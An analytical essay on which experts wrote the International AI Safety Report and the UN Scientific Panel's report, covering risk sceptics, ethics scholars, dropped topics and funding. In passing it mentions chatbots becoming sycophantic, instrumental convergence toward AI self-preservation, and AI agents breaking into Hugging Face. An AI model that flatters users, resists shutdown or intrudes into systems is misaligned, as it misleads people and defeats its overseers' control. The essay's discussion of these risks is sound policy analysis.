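Author lists give each person's employer but not their opinion of catastrophic risk, so sceptics can be counted only from their published work. Three contributors to the International AI Safety Report have published clear doubts about catastrophic risk: Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton researchers who wrote an essay on AI's slow diffusion, and Gaël Varoquaux, a computer scientist at Inria who co-founded scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library.

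| | Interim edition, 2024 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narayanan | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Varoquaux | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Kapoor | No role | Writing group | Writing group |
| LeCun | No role | No role | No role |

In 2026 that made one known sceptic among 33 writers and two among 24 senior advisers. Narayanan directs the Princeton centre where Kapoor did his doctoral research, and they usually write together, so they represent one line of argument. Other contributors may share their doubts without having written about them. Daron Acemoglu has long questioned how much AI will raise productivity, but a person can share that doubt and still worry about biological weapons.

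### Their reasons

Varoquaux (2025) headed his review of the risks "Beyond fantasms" in *AI*, the slides of a talk from the month the first full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out. His list of 14 risks includes biosecurity, cyberterrorism and "critical emergent behavior", so he doesn't rule out severe harm, but he gave separate slides only to misinformation, privacy, bias, energy use and the concentration of power. He expected "a gradual evolution in technology, a long term revolution in everyday experience", and he thought there was a bubble in AI. The talk mixed his own views with the messages of three publications, including the report's interim edition, so he may not have meant every slide as a personal opinion.

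Narayanan and Kapoor explain their reasons in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They use the phrase "normal technology" to describe AI today, to predict how it will develop in the foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They write that AI is "a tool that we can and should remain in control of", and that keeping control will require neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs.

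Their evidence is mostly about how slowly new methods come into use. They had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime. Most used statistical methods that were decades old, largely because complicated models fail in ways that testing misses. Epic, a medical software company, sold a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had in effect been detecting cases that doctors had already recognised.

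They argue that adoption in ordinary offices is also slower than it looks. In August 2024 some 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but this use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned their buildings and how people worked in them. Learning from the real world is also slow. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, whereas self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of improvement had to wait for more driving on real roads.

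From this, Narayanan and Kapoor infer that the benefits and risks of AI arise mainly when people deploy it, which gives institutions time to adjust. They recommend resilience as the main defence against catastrophe. They argue that drastic measures designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would do harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology. They offer no probabilities and call the essay a statement of a worldview. In July 2024 they had already argued in their newsletter, which now shares the essay's title, *AI as Normal Technology*, that estimates of existential risk were "too unreliable to inform policy".

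The inference from slow adoption to low risk is the weakest part of the argument. Slow adoption by hospitals does not slow criminals' use of AI, and a developer can lose control of an agent that no customer has used. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, which forecasts very rapid progress, disputes six of the essay's theses, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control AI well enough without first aligning it. Members of the group have also debated Narayanan and Kapoor directly. One of them, Eli Lifland, informally reviewed the 2026 edition, so people from both sides of this argument read the draft.

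### LeCun and the arguments nobody brings

Yann LeCun, the best-known sceptic, has had no role in any edition or on the UN Panel. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, writes that he considers the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero, and cites a 2023 post in which LeCun put it below 1 per cent.

The contributor lists name only people who took part, so they don't show whether Bengio invited LeCun. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio mentions their many debates, calls LeCun a friend and acknowledges that they are far apart on some questions about AI safety.

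LeCun's employer may explain his absence. He worked at Meta while the writers drafted the first two editions, and Bengio wrote in the interim edition that he had deliberately excluded input from the private sector to avoid conflicts of interest. According to the list of senior advisers, Pascale Fung contributed before she took a job at Meta. Companies have reviewed drafts since then but have supplied no writers. A government could still have nominated LeCun to the Expert Advisory Panel, since Japan's nominee came from Sony. LeCun has done similar official work, sitting with Varoquaux on the French government's AI commission, where, according to Varoquaux, eight of the 15 members were technology executives.

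Keeping companies out of the writing team sensibly protects the report's independence, but it could under-represent any type of sceptic who works mainly in companies. LeCun doubts that today's methods will produce dangerous machines, an argument that Narayanan and Kapoor don't rely on. His doubt is common in the field, or recently was. Only 27 per cent of the experts in Field's survey agreed that existing machine-learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence, which the survey defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

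Noema's *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk* argues from physics and biology that extinction by a rogue AI is "an extremely unlikely scenario", because such a system would have to overcome many physical limits and researchers would have several natural points to intervene. The International AI Safety Report can summarise these positions even if its writers don't hold them, and in 2026 it did report the view that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities. But people who hold a position usually know its best evidence and notice sooner when a summary has weakened it.

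### What sceptics have changed

Kapoor's work on open models, which anyone can download and modify, is the best example of a sceptic influencing the text. Ali (2025), in *Princeton SPIA Experts Contribute to Global Report on AI Safety*, reports that Kapoor led the 2025 report's section on these models. The eight-page section had no counterpart in the interim edition, and Bengio lists the subject among the additions in his 2025 foreword.

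Kapoor argued there that open models should be judged by their marginal risk, the danger they add to what people can already do without them. If one novice in 1,000 could make a dangerous pathogen with a search engine and a library, and two in 1,000 could do it with an open model as well, the marginal risk would be one in 1,000. He cited a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a class showed that malicious people could use a language model to help create a biological weapon. He said all the information involved was also on Wikipedia.

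Sceptics make this argument, but it does not always support their conclusions. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons. If later tests using the same method find that novices do much better with a model than without one, the results will count against open release.

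The 2026 edition also has a new eight-page section on building resilience in society, the same length as its section on loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor had made resilience their main recommendation the year before. Other researchers also recommend it, so their essay may not have influenced the new section.

The sceptics seem to have lost the argument over how fast AI is being adopted. In their list of key developments, Bengio and colleagues state that AI has spread "faster than previous technologies like the personal computer" and give a figure of at least 700 million weekly users. Narayanan and Kapoor had disputed this comparison in an essay ten months earlier. They accepted that 40 per cent of American adults took up generative AI within two years, against 20 per cent for personal computers within three. But they argued that AI's adoption could well have been much slower if measured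 differently, because a computer was expensive while a chatbot can be free, and counting users ignores how many hours they spend. The list leaves out this caveat, so Kapoor's place in the writing group did not ensure that his argument was represented, though he may have worked on other sections or been persuaded by new evidence.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has none of these three sceptics as a member, goes further. Its members write that AI is "not simply another emerging technology" and is the first to compress adoption from decades into months. They compare the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users with the roughly 15 years the World Wide Web took to bring the internet to a billion. The second milestone is ten times the first, a mismatch that Narayanan or Kapoor would probably have caught.

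Sceptics who take part do not necessarily endorse the result. Kapoor told Ali that the report was valuable because it showed where experts with "wildly different opinions" agree, and that setting out where they disagree also helps. He complained that safety debates had moved from evidence towards speculation about existential risk. But after the US vice-president, J.D. Vance, criticised the emphasis on safety, Kapoor defended safety work and warned that companies would take more risks if governments disowned safety. He seems to think the exercise worthwhile, which is some evidence that a sceptic can work within it, but he did not say that he agreed with the section on loss of control.

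### Recorded dissent

The only dissent printed in any edition came from Ciarán Seoighe of Science Foundation Ireland, a research funder, who was Ireland's nominee in 2024. He thought the interim edition's tone was "excessively negative". Although the text noted that the future of AI is not predetermined, he feared that readers would conclude the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did, and that policymakers would pay less attention as a result. He also wanted more on society and regulation, and called the lack of material on human rights assessments a significant omission. His complaint about tone is close to the sceptics' view, while his complaint about coverage is closer to that of the fairness-focused ethics scholars.

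In the next edition's introduction, Bengio and the other contributors added that "most of the time, in most applications", AI helps people and organisations to be more effective. This addition fits Seoighe's first complaint, though nothing in the text connects the two. As senior advisers, Narayanan and Varoquaux had no right to add a note of their own.

The UN Panel's "broad consensus" disclaimer, under which no member has to endorse every point, adds that the members' agreement is broad "but not unilateral". Nearly the same words, including the odd "unilateral", appear in *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of the UN AI Advisory Body, the temporary body that proposed the Panel. The wording is therefore not evidence of any particular disagreement among the Panel's 40 members. The one notable change makes it vaguer, because the earlier body claimed a "majority consensus", which suggests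 that a minority disagreed.

Panel members may well have disagreed about catastrophic risk, but the executive summary does not show it. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and methods of managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" and does not mention that researchers disagree about how likely these are. The interim International AI Safety Report, whose chair sceptics distrust, noted that disagreement in its highlights. The omission is surprising because the Panel has a mandate to document disagreements.

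### How many sceptics would be the right number

A panel could try to include the same share of sceptics among its authors as there is among AI experts, which surveys can help estimate. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

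For the 2026 writing team of 33, the calculation goes like this:

- Count as a sceptic anyone who agrees that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are "generally overstated". That was 43 per cent of Field's respondents, and 0.43 × 33 is about 14 writers.
- Count only people who did not agree that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Since 77 per cent agreed, that leaves 23 per cent, some of them undecided, and 0.23 × 33 is about 8 writers.
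- Return to the first definition but survey only safety researchers. Every average that Field gives for this group is a multiple of one seventh, so probably seven people answered. Their average on "overstated" was 1.57, or 11 points between them. Two people who agreed would have contributed at least 8 points and the other five at least 5, which makes 13, so no more than one agreed. One seventh of 33 is 4.7, so the team would have at most 5 sceptics.
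- Use an older and much larger survey by the research group AI Impacts. According to Field, roughly 40 per cent of its respondents put the chance of catastrophic outcomes above 10 per cent. If everyone else is a sceptic, 0.6 × 33 gives about 20 writers.

So the "right" number could be anything from none to 20. The first two results come from the same respondents, and the percentages imply that at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. A person can think, without contradiction, that the danger is exaggerated and that somebody should be working on it, which is roughly Kapoor's position.

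The percentages are also uncertain. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and Field accepts that people already interested in safety may have been more likely to do so, which would make 43 per cent too low. Most of the safety researchers came through the Cambridge fellowship that funded the study. The study was published in February 2025, well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and expert opinion may have changed since.

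These figures cannot be compared fairly with the one known sceptic on the writing team, because ticking a box in a survey is much easier than publishing an essay. The secretariat could instead run a ten-minute anonymous poll of the writers and senior advisers, using Field's statements, and print the results alongside the list of contributors. If 12 of the 33 writers thought catastrophic risk overstated, complaints that sceptics are missing would be much weaker, whereas they would be justified if only Kapoor did.

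### Whether sceptics know less

Matching the balance of opinion in the profession makes sense only if its members have thought about the question, and Field found that many had not. Only 21 per cent knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as preserving themselves. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI that outperforms its supervisors. Of those who knew the term well, 15 per cent agreed that people can always just turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not having read the safety literature than from rejecting it.

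The statistics don't show that scepticism comes mainly from unfamiliarity with AI safety, which would be a reason to include few sceptics in a safety report. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in opinion. Scepticism could also cause the unfamiliarity, since people who find an idea implausible seldom go on to read about it. When Field gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about AI or other new technologies, their opinions hardly changed, although a few pages is a weak test of whether reading changes people's minds.

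The safety researchers, in turn, knew somewhat less than the others about standard machine-learning concepts. One respondent thought the pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", a political objection that more reading about AI agents would not answer. Narayanan and Kapoor plainly know the literature they criticise. An assessment should choose sceptics like them, who can say which claim they reject and why, rather than people who have never looked into the matter.

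### Choosing authors by their opinions

Many scientists would object to selecting anyone for their views. If Kapoor has his place because he is a sceptic, he is there to represent other sceptics. He and a colleague from a risk institute might then agree on a sentence because both sides accept it, whether or not it is the best reading of the evidence. Every other group with a grievance could also demand a place. Climate scientists have rightly resisted such demands, because the evidence that people are warming the planet is overwhelming.

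Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* reports that Bengio contrasted AI with climate science, where scientists agree more. If experts have no settled view of how likely an AI catastrophe is, an organiser who leaves out one side cannot claim merely to be following the science.

Early dissent can also improve a report without any bargaining. The 2025 edition covers marginal risk because someone who cared about it was there when the section was planned. A reviewer who proposed it a month before publication would probably have got only a sentence. Marginal risk is a method of comparison, so contributors who disagree about open models can apply it and accept the result. Negotiation is a greater danger where no such test is available, as with the probability of extinction. There the writers should describe the disagreement instead of settling on a middle estimate.

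This suggests that organisers could recruit without a quota by listing the main reasons for expecting a catastrophe and for doubting one, then making sure that the writing team includes someone able to defend each. The 2026 team had a good advocate for slow diffusion but, as far as its members' publications show, none for LeCun's doubts about the technology.

### Minority statements and writing with opponents

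Contributors who cannot accept a passage could publish a short signed statement, as dissenting judges do. Readers would learn who objects and why, and could look up the dissenter's record and interests. The disclaimers in both assessments include none of this information. The majority would also have good reason to check a paragraph twice if they expected a public objection from Narayanan.

Dissenting statements have drawbacks. A lone dissenter may get more press coverage than the 32 colleagues who disagree, and a lobbyist can quote the dissent as if it were the report. Writers might also leave a strong objection out of the main text because it has its own page at the back. It would help to limit each statement to one page, require it to cite evidence and name a finding that would change the author's mind, and let the writing team print a reply. The interim edition shows that the format works,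 since Seoighe's two notes took up less than a page and did the report no visible harm.

In an adversarial collaboration, which is more demanding, opponents agree in advance on the question and on what evidence would count, then write up the result together. The Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, tried something like this with 22 people and published the results in 2024. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much after long discussions. They also looked for questions that events would settle by 2030, but even one of the best was expected to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

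The people writing an assessment don't have to agree, but they do have to describe their disagreement in words that both sides accept. Narayanan and Kapoor showed this was possible in November 2025, when they and members of the AI Futures Project published a joint article in the magazine *Asterisk* on what they agree about. They agreed on more than their public quarrel would suggest, including that nobody has solved the alignment problem and that transparency and auditing are useful.

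In its next edition, the International AI Safety Report could have a sceptic and someone worried about catastrophe draft the opening pages of one section together, and loss of control is the natural choice. They would set out what both accept, where they disagree and what evidence would bring them closer. This would take longer than ordinary drafting, which is a serious problem for an annual report, so it would not suit every section. Signed statements take little enough work to offer to every contributor. The UN Panel could adopt them at once, because its members are already free to disagree with any point and lack only a place to do so in print.

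## Whether fairness-focused ethics scholars are represented

Fairness-focused ethics scholars have had more seats on the International AI Safety Report than risk sceptics, and about as many in 2026 as in earlier editions. But the 2026 edition has no section on bias, privacy or market concentration, which are among their main subjects. The UN Panel covered several of these subjects, though one critic complains that its language on them hides the people who build AI.

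### Who took part

The table lists people best known for work on discrimination, rights or the social harm AI does. Someone else might add or remove two or three names.

| | Main work | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deborah Raji | Audits of AI products | Writing group | Writing group | No role |
| Chinasa Okolo | AI in developing countries | Writing group | Writing group | No role |
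| Hoda Heidari | Fairness in machine learning | Writing group | Writing group | No role |
| Shalaleh Rismani | Safety engineering applied to social harms | No role | No role | Core writer |
| Atoosa Kasirzadeh | Philosophy of AI | No role | No role | Writing group |
| Usman Gohar | Fairness in machine learning | No role | No role | Writing group |
| Alondra Nelson | Sociology of science and technology | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
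| Vidushi Marda | Law and human rights | Senior adviser | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |
| Susan Leavy | Gender bias in language technology | No role | Senior adviser | Senior adviser |

Raji, Okolo and Heidari left after the 2025 edition, and three other fairness-focused scholars replaced them. These scholars' share of the writing team fell from 3 of 17 in 2024 to 3 of 30 in 2025 and 3 of 33 in 2026 because the team grew. Most of the drop came in 2025, when the report still covered bias.

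The newcomers work on somewhat different things. Raji became known for testing commercial facial recognition products and publishing their error rates for women and people with darker skin. Rismani takes methods that engineers developed for aircraft and industrial plants and uses them to look for harm to people. Gohar has surveyed research on fairness towards people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once.

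Kasirzadeh is harder to classify. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she argues that AI could cause an existential catastrophe through many smaller harms that gradually weaken society, as well as through a sudden takeover. This puts her partly in the camp that stresses catastrophic risk, so Gebru, who objects to that camp's priorities, might not feel represented by her.

Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers in 2026, is also a philosopher who works on the ethics of AI, though not mainly on fairness. In a 2020 paper, she and Jess Whittlestone argued that dividing the field into near-term and long-term concerns lumps together several separate disagreements. So the 2026 team had ethicists in senior positions, but most of them already worked across the divide between the camps.

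Nelson, who oversaw the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, and Marda, a lawyer, have advised on every main edition but drafted none. Nelson seems to have kept pressing her concerns. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* summarises a discussion of the 2026 edition in which a speaker called "Alondra", almost certainly Nelson, asked for more attention to lost autonomy, manipulation, social cohesion and anxiety about jobs. She thought these harms compound one another and threaten democracy. The edition has sections on autonomy, manipulation and jobs, but none on social cohesion.

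Reviewers from the same field include Abigail Jacobs, who co-wrote a widely used paper on how to measure fairness, and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit that studies bias in algorithms. But none of the three editions acknowledges help from Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute, or from the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, two New York organisations that study AI's effects on society. These organisations may have refused to take part.

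### What the 2026 edition left out

In Bengio's 2025 edition, the chapter on risks is about 95 pages long. Six of its sections have no counterpart in 2026:

- the environment (11 pages)
- bias (8 pages)
- privacy (5 pages)
- copyright (5 pages)
- market concentration and single points of failure (5 pages)
- the global divide in AI research (4 pages)

Together they fill 38 pages, two fifths of the chapter. The section on the environment is the longest, a page longer than the one on loss of control.

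In a footnote, Bengio and colleagues give bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright as examples of subjects the new edition no longer covers. They don't mention the other two. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister who wrote one of the forewords, praises the edition for reviewing one of those two, "concentration of power". He seems to have missed that the edition has no section on it.

The new scope still includes some present harm. Emerging risks are those at the frontier of AI's capabilities, but Bengio and colleagues add that some are already causing documented harm. The edition covers sexual images that criminals make of people without their consent, fraud, and effects on jobs. But less advanced systems can also produce fraud and fake images, so the definition alone does not explain why these subjects stayed and bias was dropped. A new model that ranks job applicants unfairly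 is as much a frontier system as one that writes scam emails. The choice required judgment, and a fairness-focused scholar could reasonably have chosen differently.

The 2026 edition covers safety risks at the frontier, such as misuse and loss of control, and leaves wider effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy to other assessments, including the UN Panel's. Bengio and colleagues justify this choice partly on the grounds that careful analysis is especially useful where little is settled. They also refer to the declaration that governments issued at the Bletchley summit, which emphasised the frontier risks while recognising the wider effects.

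This division of labour is sensible in principle, but if the planners settled the scope during the planning phase, they left these subjects to the UN Panel before it existed. That phase ended in July 2025, the month before the General Assembly created the panel and seven months before it appointed the members. Governments had agreed in 2024 to set up such a panel, so the planners had good reason to expect one, but they could not have known who would sit on it or how much it would write about bias.

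### Whether the authors or the scope changed first

The lists of writers give little support to the suspicion that Bengio's team dropped the ethics scholars and that their subjects disappeared with them. Raji, Okolo and Heidari were among the 17 writers of the interim report, and all three had left by 2026, as had 13 of the 17 overall. If those 13 had been chosen at random, the chance that all three would be among them is 13/17 × 12/16 × 11/15, or about 42 per cent. Their departure is therefore unsurprising in a team that changed most of its members.

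The chair replaced them with Gohar and Rismani, either of whom could have written a section on bias. This is also evidence that the chair was not trying to drop the subject.

A second possibility is that the scope changed first and guided recruitment, as seems to have happened when Emma Strubell left along with the environmental section. This fits better, because the 2026 newcomers have all published on safety or catastrophic risk as well as on fairness or ethics. However, the number of ethics scholars stayed the same even though the scope narrowed.

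There is also some evidence that writers influence which subjects are covered. The 2025 edition had no section on risks to human autonomy, but the 2026 edition does. Prunkl had published on AI and autonomy years before she became a lead writer. Her interest may have helped to get the subject included, or the planners may have chosen the subject and then thought of her.

The interim edition had about three pages on technical approaches to fairness, including a subsection on whether fairness in general-purpose AI is achievable at all. The next edition had no such section, although all three ethics scholars were still writing for it. Its section on bias grew from about two pages to eight and may have absorbed some of the material.

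The published record doesn't include the dates of recruitment, the date of the decision on scope, or the names of the people consulted about that decision, so the order of events is uncertain. On the available evidence, the most likely of the explanations considered here is that the scope was decided first and influenced recruitment, and the least likely is deliberate exclusion.

### How far the UN Panel fills the gap

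At least four members of the UN Panel have spent much of their careers on the subjects that the other report dropped. One is Heidari, and another is Aleksandra Korolova, who helped show that Facebook's advert delivery system could skew job and housing adverts by gender and race even when the advertiser had not asked for it. Mark Coeckelbergh wrote a textbook on AI ethics, and Sonia Livingstone studies children's rights online.

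The UN biographies suggest a few more fairness-focused scholars. Rita Orji of Dalhousie University in Canada works on "human-centered, equitable, and responsible AI", and Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria co-founded Masakhane, a network that develops language technology for Africa. None of the 40 biographies contains the word "bias" or "discrimination", and several use "responsible AI" instead. People described with that phrase range from academic critics to managers who write a company's rules, so it is a poor way to count such scholars.

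The preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is strong on some of the concerns of fairness-focused ethics scholars, especially language. More than 7,000 languages are in use, but developers train and optimise AI for only a small fraction of them. Over 1,000 more already have the social and digital foundations they would need. In Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned a sentence about intravenous antibiotics into one about intravenous insecticides. The Panel also gives children a good deal of attention, citing an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes.

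The UN Panel gives discrimination much less attention, addressing it directly in only a few scattered sentences. One of them presents the finding that badly designed or tested systems can contribute to unjust outcomes. That finding rests on three papers from the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, the main meeting in the field, so the Panel did use the right literature. But readers looking for a replacement for the eight pages on bias in the 2025 International AI Safety Report would find a much thinner account. Copyright gets even less attention, with two passing mentions.

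Thematic briefs could fill this gap. The Panel's published list of possible subjects includes the environment, child safety, the effectiveness of governance, and sectors such as courts and financial markets. Bias is not on the list, but the list is open-ended, and a brief on courts would probably have to discuss bias. The first brief was on loss of control, a subject that the International AI Safety Report had kept, so the division of labour has so far led to overlap on that subject and left a gap on discrimination.

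### AI safety on whose terms

In July 2023, before either assessment existed, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* in *Science*. They accepted that advanced AI could be dangerous, but thought the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate. Companies were investing in this research, they wrote, while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from existing products. They argued that limiting present and future dangers required a sociotechnical approach, which studies a system together with the people who build it, the institutions that use it and those it affects.

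On this argument, an assessment could include a chapter on bias and still fail to take a sociotechnical view, if it treated bias as just another technical fault. It could also discuss loss of control in a sociotechnical way, by asking who released the system, what they hoped to gain and who could have stopped them.

The UN Panel's first report drew a similar criticism three years later. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) traced how official definitions of AI have changed. In 2019 the OECD described a system that pursues "human-defined objectives" and is designed to operate with some autonomy. In 2023 the OECD removed the references to humans and design. The EU's AI Act restored the reference to design in 2024 but not the one to humans. The UN Panel's definition omits humans, design and objectives. It describes systems that "perceive, learn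 and act", and adds that modern ones learn from experience represented by data.

Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, calls this the "system from nowhere". He thinks such a definition affects policy because a country without its own experts may adopt it, and its officials will then ask what AI does instead of what companies decided. He traces the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, which focuses on systems that act in ways their designers did not expect. He also argues that warnings about terrifyingly powerful products are free advertising for the companies that make them.

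### Whether the Panel leaves people out

Salvaggio is right about the definition. A few lines later, the Panel mentions people as the source of the texts, images and code that models learn from, but not as designers. Salvaggio is also right about some of the wording elsewhere. The Panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", the habit of flattering users and agreeing with them, because humans prefer such responses. Read literally, this puts the blame on chatbots and their users, although companies chose to train chatbots on people's ratings and then released them.

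The sentence "Developers trained chatbots on ratings from people who liked agreement, and the chatbots became sycophantic" could keep both the finding and the people responsible, without claiming that the developers wanted this. A company can be accountable for behaviour that surprised it, just as a car manufacturer is responsible for brakes it never intended to fail. Salvaggio sometimes overlooks this and writes as if behaviour must be either engineered or emergent.

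But his claim that the people responsible for harm are "effectively absent" from the report goes too far. The Panel found that 91 per cent of notable AI models in 2025 came from the private sector, and concluded that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It names ASML, TSMC and NVIDIA as companies that each dominate a step in the supply of AI chips. It adds that because AI companies largely design the tests of their own products, assurance of safety depends mostly on "developer goodwill". It also warns that concentrated AI capacity could lead to regulatory capture, in which companies control the officials meant to regulate them.

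Persuasion is the clearest counterexample. The Panel calls AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable", and supports this with measurements of two choices that people make. Further training after the initial stage can make a model up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changes to its instructions can add another 27 per cent.

Salvaggio praises one bullet point, in which the Panel attributes harm primarily to design and deployment decisions. The sentence is about systems that influence people through targeting and amplification, and he wants the Panel to apply its reasoning to the whole industry. He has a point, because the same reasoning would apply to sycophancy or to a poorly secured test of AI agents.

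The Panel's report describes AI in two ways. Its passages on markets, democracy and culture describe firms and designers making choices that affect other people, while its passages on deception and on what AI is describe the system acting alone. The executive summary includes the concentration of AI in a few firms and countries, but not the finding on design decisions or the phrase about engineered persuasion. The Panel doesn't identify who drafted each passage, so outsiders can't tell whether members like Korolova and Livingstone wrote the first kind and machine-learning researchers the second. The pattern is what one would expect if ethics scholars had influence over their own sections but less over the report's overall framing.

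The Panel covers the power of AI companies far better than it covers the workers who label their data and filter violent or abusive material. It calls human-labelled data a "bottleneck" for developers and lists data annotation as a link in a supply chain that needs further study, but it does not discuss these workers' pay or conditions. Exploited labour was one of the harms that Gebru and her co-authors prioritised in 2023, and Salvaggio makes the same complaint.

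### Whether this is Bengio's outlook

The link to Bengio is the weakest part of the argument. The OECD removed the human-defined objectives in 2023, long before the Panel existed, and Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook had already defined machine learning as a program's performance at a task improving with experience. Most of the Panel's members are computer scientists, and any of them might have written the phrase out of habit. The Panel's explanation of how language models work, for example, adapts an article by Panel member Bernhard Schölkopf and Léon Bottou.

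The Panel's shortened version of Mitchell's definition leaves out the task and the measure of success. In commercial AI, the company chooses both. Restoring them would answer much of Salvaggio's objection without changing the science.

Bengio does talk about machines as Salvaggio describes. IPS News's account of the launch quotes him as saying that the subject is "the growing intelligence of machines", and that intelligence gives power. But his policy proposals, such as licences and a registry of incidents, would make developers more accountable. A writer worried about loss of control may focus on the machine, but can still ask who built it.

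Salvaggio's comparison with climate science is more useful than his remarks on Bengio. Climate assessments attribute global warming to human activity, which is a finding rather than a recommendation. Where the evidence allows, the UN Panel could likewise attribute particular harms to particular decisions without breaking its rule against prescribing policy.

### Two literatures with few shared authors

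Assessments summarise published research, so a division in the research can carry over into the assessment. In *Mind the Gap!* (2025), Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from 12 major machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either the safety or the ethics community. About 5 per cent of the papers accounted for over 85 per cent of the links between the two communities, and removing a small number of the best-connected people from the analysis made the separation much sharper.

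The first figure should be judged against the relative sizes of the two groups. If authors paired up at random, about half of all collaborations would stay inside one group with groups of equal size, and 82 per cent would with one group nine times as large as the other. The concentration of links in a few papers is better evidence of a split. The sample probably misses much of the ethics research in law, philosophy and sociology, where safety researchers seldom publish, so the true separation could be wider.

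Bálint Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025) describe a less divided field in *AI Safety for Everyone*, a review of mainly peer-reviewed research. They found a large body of safety work on practical problems with current systems, and warned that equating safety with existential risk could drive away researchers who care about safety for other reasons. The two studies are compatible because researchers can work on similar problems and still seldom write together, especially if they use different terms for the same thing.

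The few people who connect the safety and ethics literatures are the obvious authors to recruit, because they know both sets of evidence and colleagues on either side are likely to read their work. Kasirzadeh and Rismani are good examples, and their presence in 2026 was a gain. But people who have built careers working with both sides are less likely to reject the terms of the exercise. A team made up of them could include ethics scholars in every chapter and never hear Gebru's objection in its strongest form.

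Critics who have no seat on an assessment can still influence it by being cited. The UN Panel, for example, cites a 2025 paper that Raji co-wrote on evaluating generative AI. Being cited gives her no say in the outline or the definitions, where Lazar, Nelson and Salvaggio see the problem. The Panel can consult outside experts, so it could ask Raji, Gebru or a researcher who has interviewed data workers to help plan a thematic brief on the people behind AI systems.

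## Funders, employers and declared interests

Someone has a conflict of interest when they stand to gain or lose something from an assessment's conclusions, such as money, a job, a research grant or professional standing, in a way that could affect their judgement. An author can have a conflict and still judge every paper fairly, because the term describes only their situation.

A firm opinion differs from a financial interest in what the person would lose by admitting that the evidence was against them. An economist who has predicted that AI will destroy millions of jobs would lose some pride. If she also owned shares in a company that sells retraining courses, she would lose money too, and she would still own the shares after changing her mind.

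Bengio has said publicly since 2023 that advanced AI could be catastrophic. He also has an interest in what assessments conclude, because donors to his non-profit, LawZero, would have less reason to support it if one found that ordinary training methods were safe. LeCun had the opposite opinion and interest when he worked for Meta and doubted the danger.

### Who pays for the two bodies

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report and provides part of its secretariat. It cannot dictate the text, but it has an interest in what the report says. The government's AI Security Institute exists to test AI models, and a finding that such tests were useless would embarrass the officials who support the writers.

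The UN Panel began with almost no money of its own. The UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged states, companies, financial institutions and foundations to contribute voluntarily. When a journalist pointed out in February 2026 that the UN had no resources to spare, Guterres replied that he was sure there would be many ways to find the money (*Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*).

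By July the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic group. In the Panel's report, the secretariat thanks them for money and in-kind help such as staff time, and writes that the Panel could not have done its work without them. Two of the secretariat's staff handle fundraising and logistics. None of the donors is an AI company, but the General Assembly's terms would allow one to donate.

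Donor governments do not seem to have gained seats in return for their money. Germany has two members, the most any country may have, but so do China, which is not a listed donor, and the United States, which voted against the appointments. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records the vote as 117 to two, with only Paraguay and the United States against.

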